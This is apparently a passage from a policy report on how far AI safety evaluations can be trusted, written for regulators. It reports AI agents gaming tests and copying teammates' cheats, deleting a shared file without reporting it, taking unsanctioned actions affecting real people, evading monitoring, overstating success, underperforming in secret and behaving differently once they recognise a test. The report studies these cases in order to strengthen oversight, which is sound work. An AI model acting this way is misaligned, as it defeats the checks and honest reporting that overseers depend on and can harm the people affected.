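The rule of three gives the best case, because real agents influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Some agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

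An evaluator who tested such agents one at a time could measure a low rate quite accurately and still badly underestimate what a team of them would do. Agents can also affect one another by accident during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. However, some later agents had used accounts left behind by earlier ones, so these were not 43 separate trials.

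Test conditions also differ from real use, sometimes in ways that look trivial. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under those instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although it rose for four models. An evaluator could honestly report either figure, but a regulator could not infer from either how often models would cheat when a customer writes the instructions in a hurry.

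Only one of the 22 models never cheated under the ordinary instructions. The study's 1,518 runs work out to one attempt per model, task and set of instructions, so that model had 23 clean runs. It could still cheat up to 12% of the time, according to the exact version of the formula.

Evaluators also miss some failures. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an AI monitor searched the records of cyber tests for cheating. AISI treats the rates it found as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. The minimum for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models helped little, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

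When a monitor misses some failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises by a predictable amount. If the monitor catches only half of all failures, 300 apparently clean runs give an upper limit of 2% instead of 1%. An evaluator should therefore report what share of failures its monitor catches, along with the number of runs.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker shows both the value and the limits of such figures. It covers 17 sets of tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Twenty models have a score on those tests, calculated as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

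Faisal (2026) describes a typical case in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table shows five of the scores and, for each, how often a model with exactly that rate would complete a short series of independent runs without cheating.

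| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of 10 clean runs | Chance of 100 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 92% | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 66% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 43% | under 0.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An evaluator who did ten runs would almost certainly see the last two models cheat. With 100 runs, the evaluator would still miss GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating nearly half the time, and would need about 375 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing therefore becomes more expensive as developers make models safer, because rarer cheating takes more runs to detect.

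The averages also don't show where the cheating happens. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the model would be a serious problem for a company whose work resembled that one scenario, even though 0.8% is the best score in the table.

Repeated runs do not make up for a small number of scenarios. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant five times, but five attempts at the same task reveal little about a different task. A model that did not cheat in any of the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones. Even that figure assumes that Gray Swan picked its scenarios at random from real work, which nobody knows how to do.

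Small differences between models may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is not very secure, though its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly is. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. A regulator that relied on its tracker would want to know which developers buy them.

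### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers often combine many test results into a written argument that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. Its argument has eight main claims. For example, Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and thinks the misalignment it already knows about would cause little harm. It also thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Anthropic bases this last claim partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its own alignment tests.

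Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

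METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had left out of the public version of the report.

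A regulator who read only that the risk was low would not know how soon that conclusion could become outdated. If a model is safe because it lacks some ability, someone has to check again when the developer trains a stronger model. METR had already run out of tasks hard enough to find the limits of Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers.

In its May review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

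Access to more information did not remove all uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR explained in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Australian officials with the same documents would probably have found them at least as hard to interpret.

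### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in deployment, just as a driver slows down after spotting a speed camera. The test would then provide little evidence of how the model normally behaves.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 examples from 61 sources. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test transcript and one real one, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time.

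The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This result is more worrying than the 13% figure because it suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour.

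In August 2026 Anthropic listed as a limitation of its risk report that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal how often this happens. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and they might also recognise tests without mentioning it.

Models also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins in which the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but the systems were real. A model that is reckless only when it believes nothing is at stake may still do damage if that belief is wrong.

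A test provides less evidence about a model's normal behaviour if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 runs but recognises 240 of them as tests. At worst, only the other 60 are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to 5%. In practice, an evaluator would not know which 60.

Some models have also underperformed without disclosing it. A low score therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

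### What tests do well

Evaluators can reply that much of their work does not depend on proving a model safe. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one. If the 12 tests were independent attempts at the same task, GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score implies a success rate of at least 78%, and 12 failures for GPT-5.6 Sol would imply a rate of at most 22%. Twelve attempts can therefore show a large difference between two models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the comparison covers only their abilities.

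Comparisons are also less sensitive to unrealistic conditions than individual scores. If a test makes every model cheat twice as often as it would in real use, the scores are wrong but still rank the models correctly. A regulator should be wary of any single safety ranking, however, because the order may change from one danger to another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models, which cheated more than their OpenAI and Anthropic rivals, were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read.

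Testers are particularly good at finding weak safeguards, because the developer can check each successful attack. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) and AISI ran a month-long public contest in which participants tried to make AI agents do any of 44 harmful things. They made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 succeeded.

In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 25 to have a 95% chance of beating the Nvidia model, and about 1,000 for the same chance against GPT-6.1 Terra. Neither model is secure against a patient attacker, but a company is much more likely to notice someone who has tried 1,000 times than someone who has tried 25 times.

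Preparing for an evaluation can also lead a developer to check its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts of its fourth break-in, and it found them only while gathering material to share with METR.

### What a regulator could do with a result

Of a regulator's options, publishing a score requires the least certainty, provided the regulator also publishes the method. NIST set a good example by presenting its figures on cheating as what its tool had detected, not as absolute claims about any model. An Australian report could state the number of runs, the safeguards in place and the upper limit on the rate of any failure the evaluator did not see.

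Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to publication than statistics. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions on AI research in November, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose any redactions, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss. The bill could give Australian evaluators the same right, so that readers would at least know how much of the case they were taking on trust.

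A single attack that works every time is enough to justify requiring a fix. Checking the fix is harder because it requires evidence about what the model will not do. A developer might block the exact wording the evaluator used and leave the weakness in place. The regulator should ask for a new round of attacks by people who have not seen the fix, and decide beforehand how many of those attacks must fail.

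Conditions on how a company may use or sell a model can rest on weaker evidence, because the regulator can remove them later. The regulator might require live monitoring of agents with internet access, or a release to a few customers first. A limited release would also produce far more runs than an evaluator could afford. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them. Agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% as well, and the two groups may overlap. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce, the organisation that did the study, so they may not represent all users. The method is still promising for detecting everyday misconduct, but it would be a bad way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

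If the law let the regulator delay a release, present tests could justify a short delay when they showed both that a model had a dangerous ability and that people could get around its safeguards. They would give much weaker support for a long delay based on how a model behaved in a simulation, since changing the instructions might change the result. When it imposes a delay, the regulator should name the faults that the developer has to fix and the tests that the model has to pass for the delay to end. Requiring the developer to prove that its model would never misbehave would turn the delay into a ban, because no amount of testing could prove that.

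Penalties need the strongest evidence. An Australian court hearing a civil penalty case decides on the balance of probabilities, but takes the seriousness of the allegation into account. Refusing access or hiding a bad result would be fairly easy to prove, because emails and records would show what the company did. Failure to manage a dangerous model would be much harder to prove, because the regulator would have to show that the result was repeatable, that it applied to the model as the company used or sold it, and that the company had not responded properly. Tests of how a model tends to behave would rarely establish all this without the company's internal records. A defence lawyer would also ask how the evaluator had counted cheating, which made a large difference to METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

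If a company defends itself by citing an evaluation that found no failures, the court should ask how many runs the evaluation included. Agents that complete 300 runs without failing might still fail 1% of the time, which would mean 10,000 failures a day if they do a million tasks a day.
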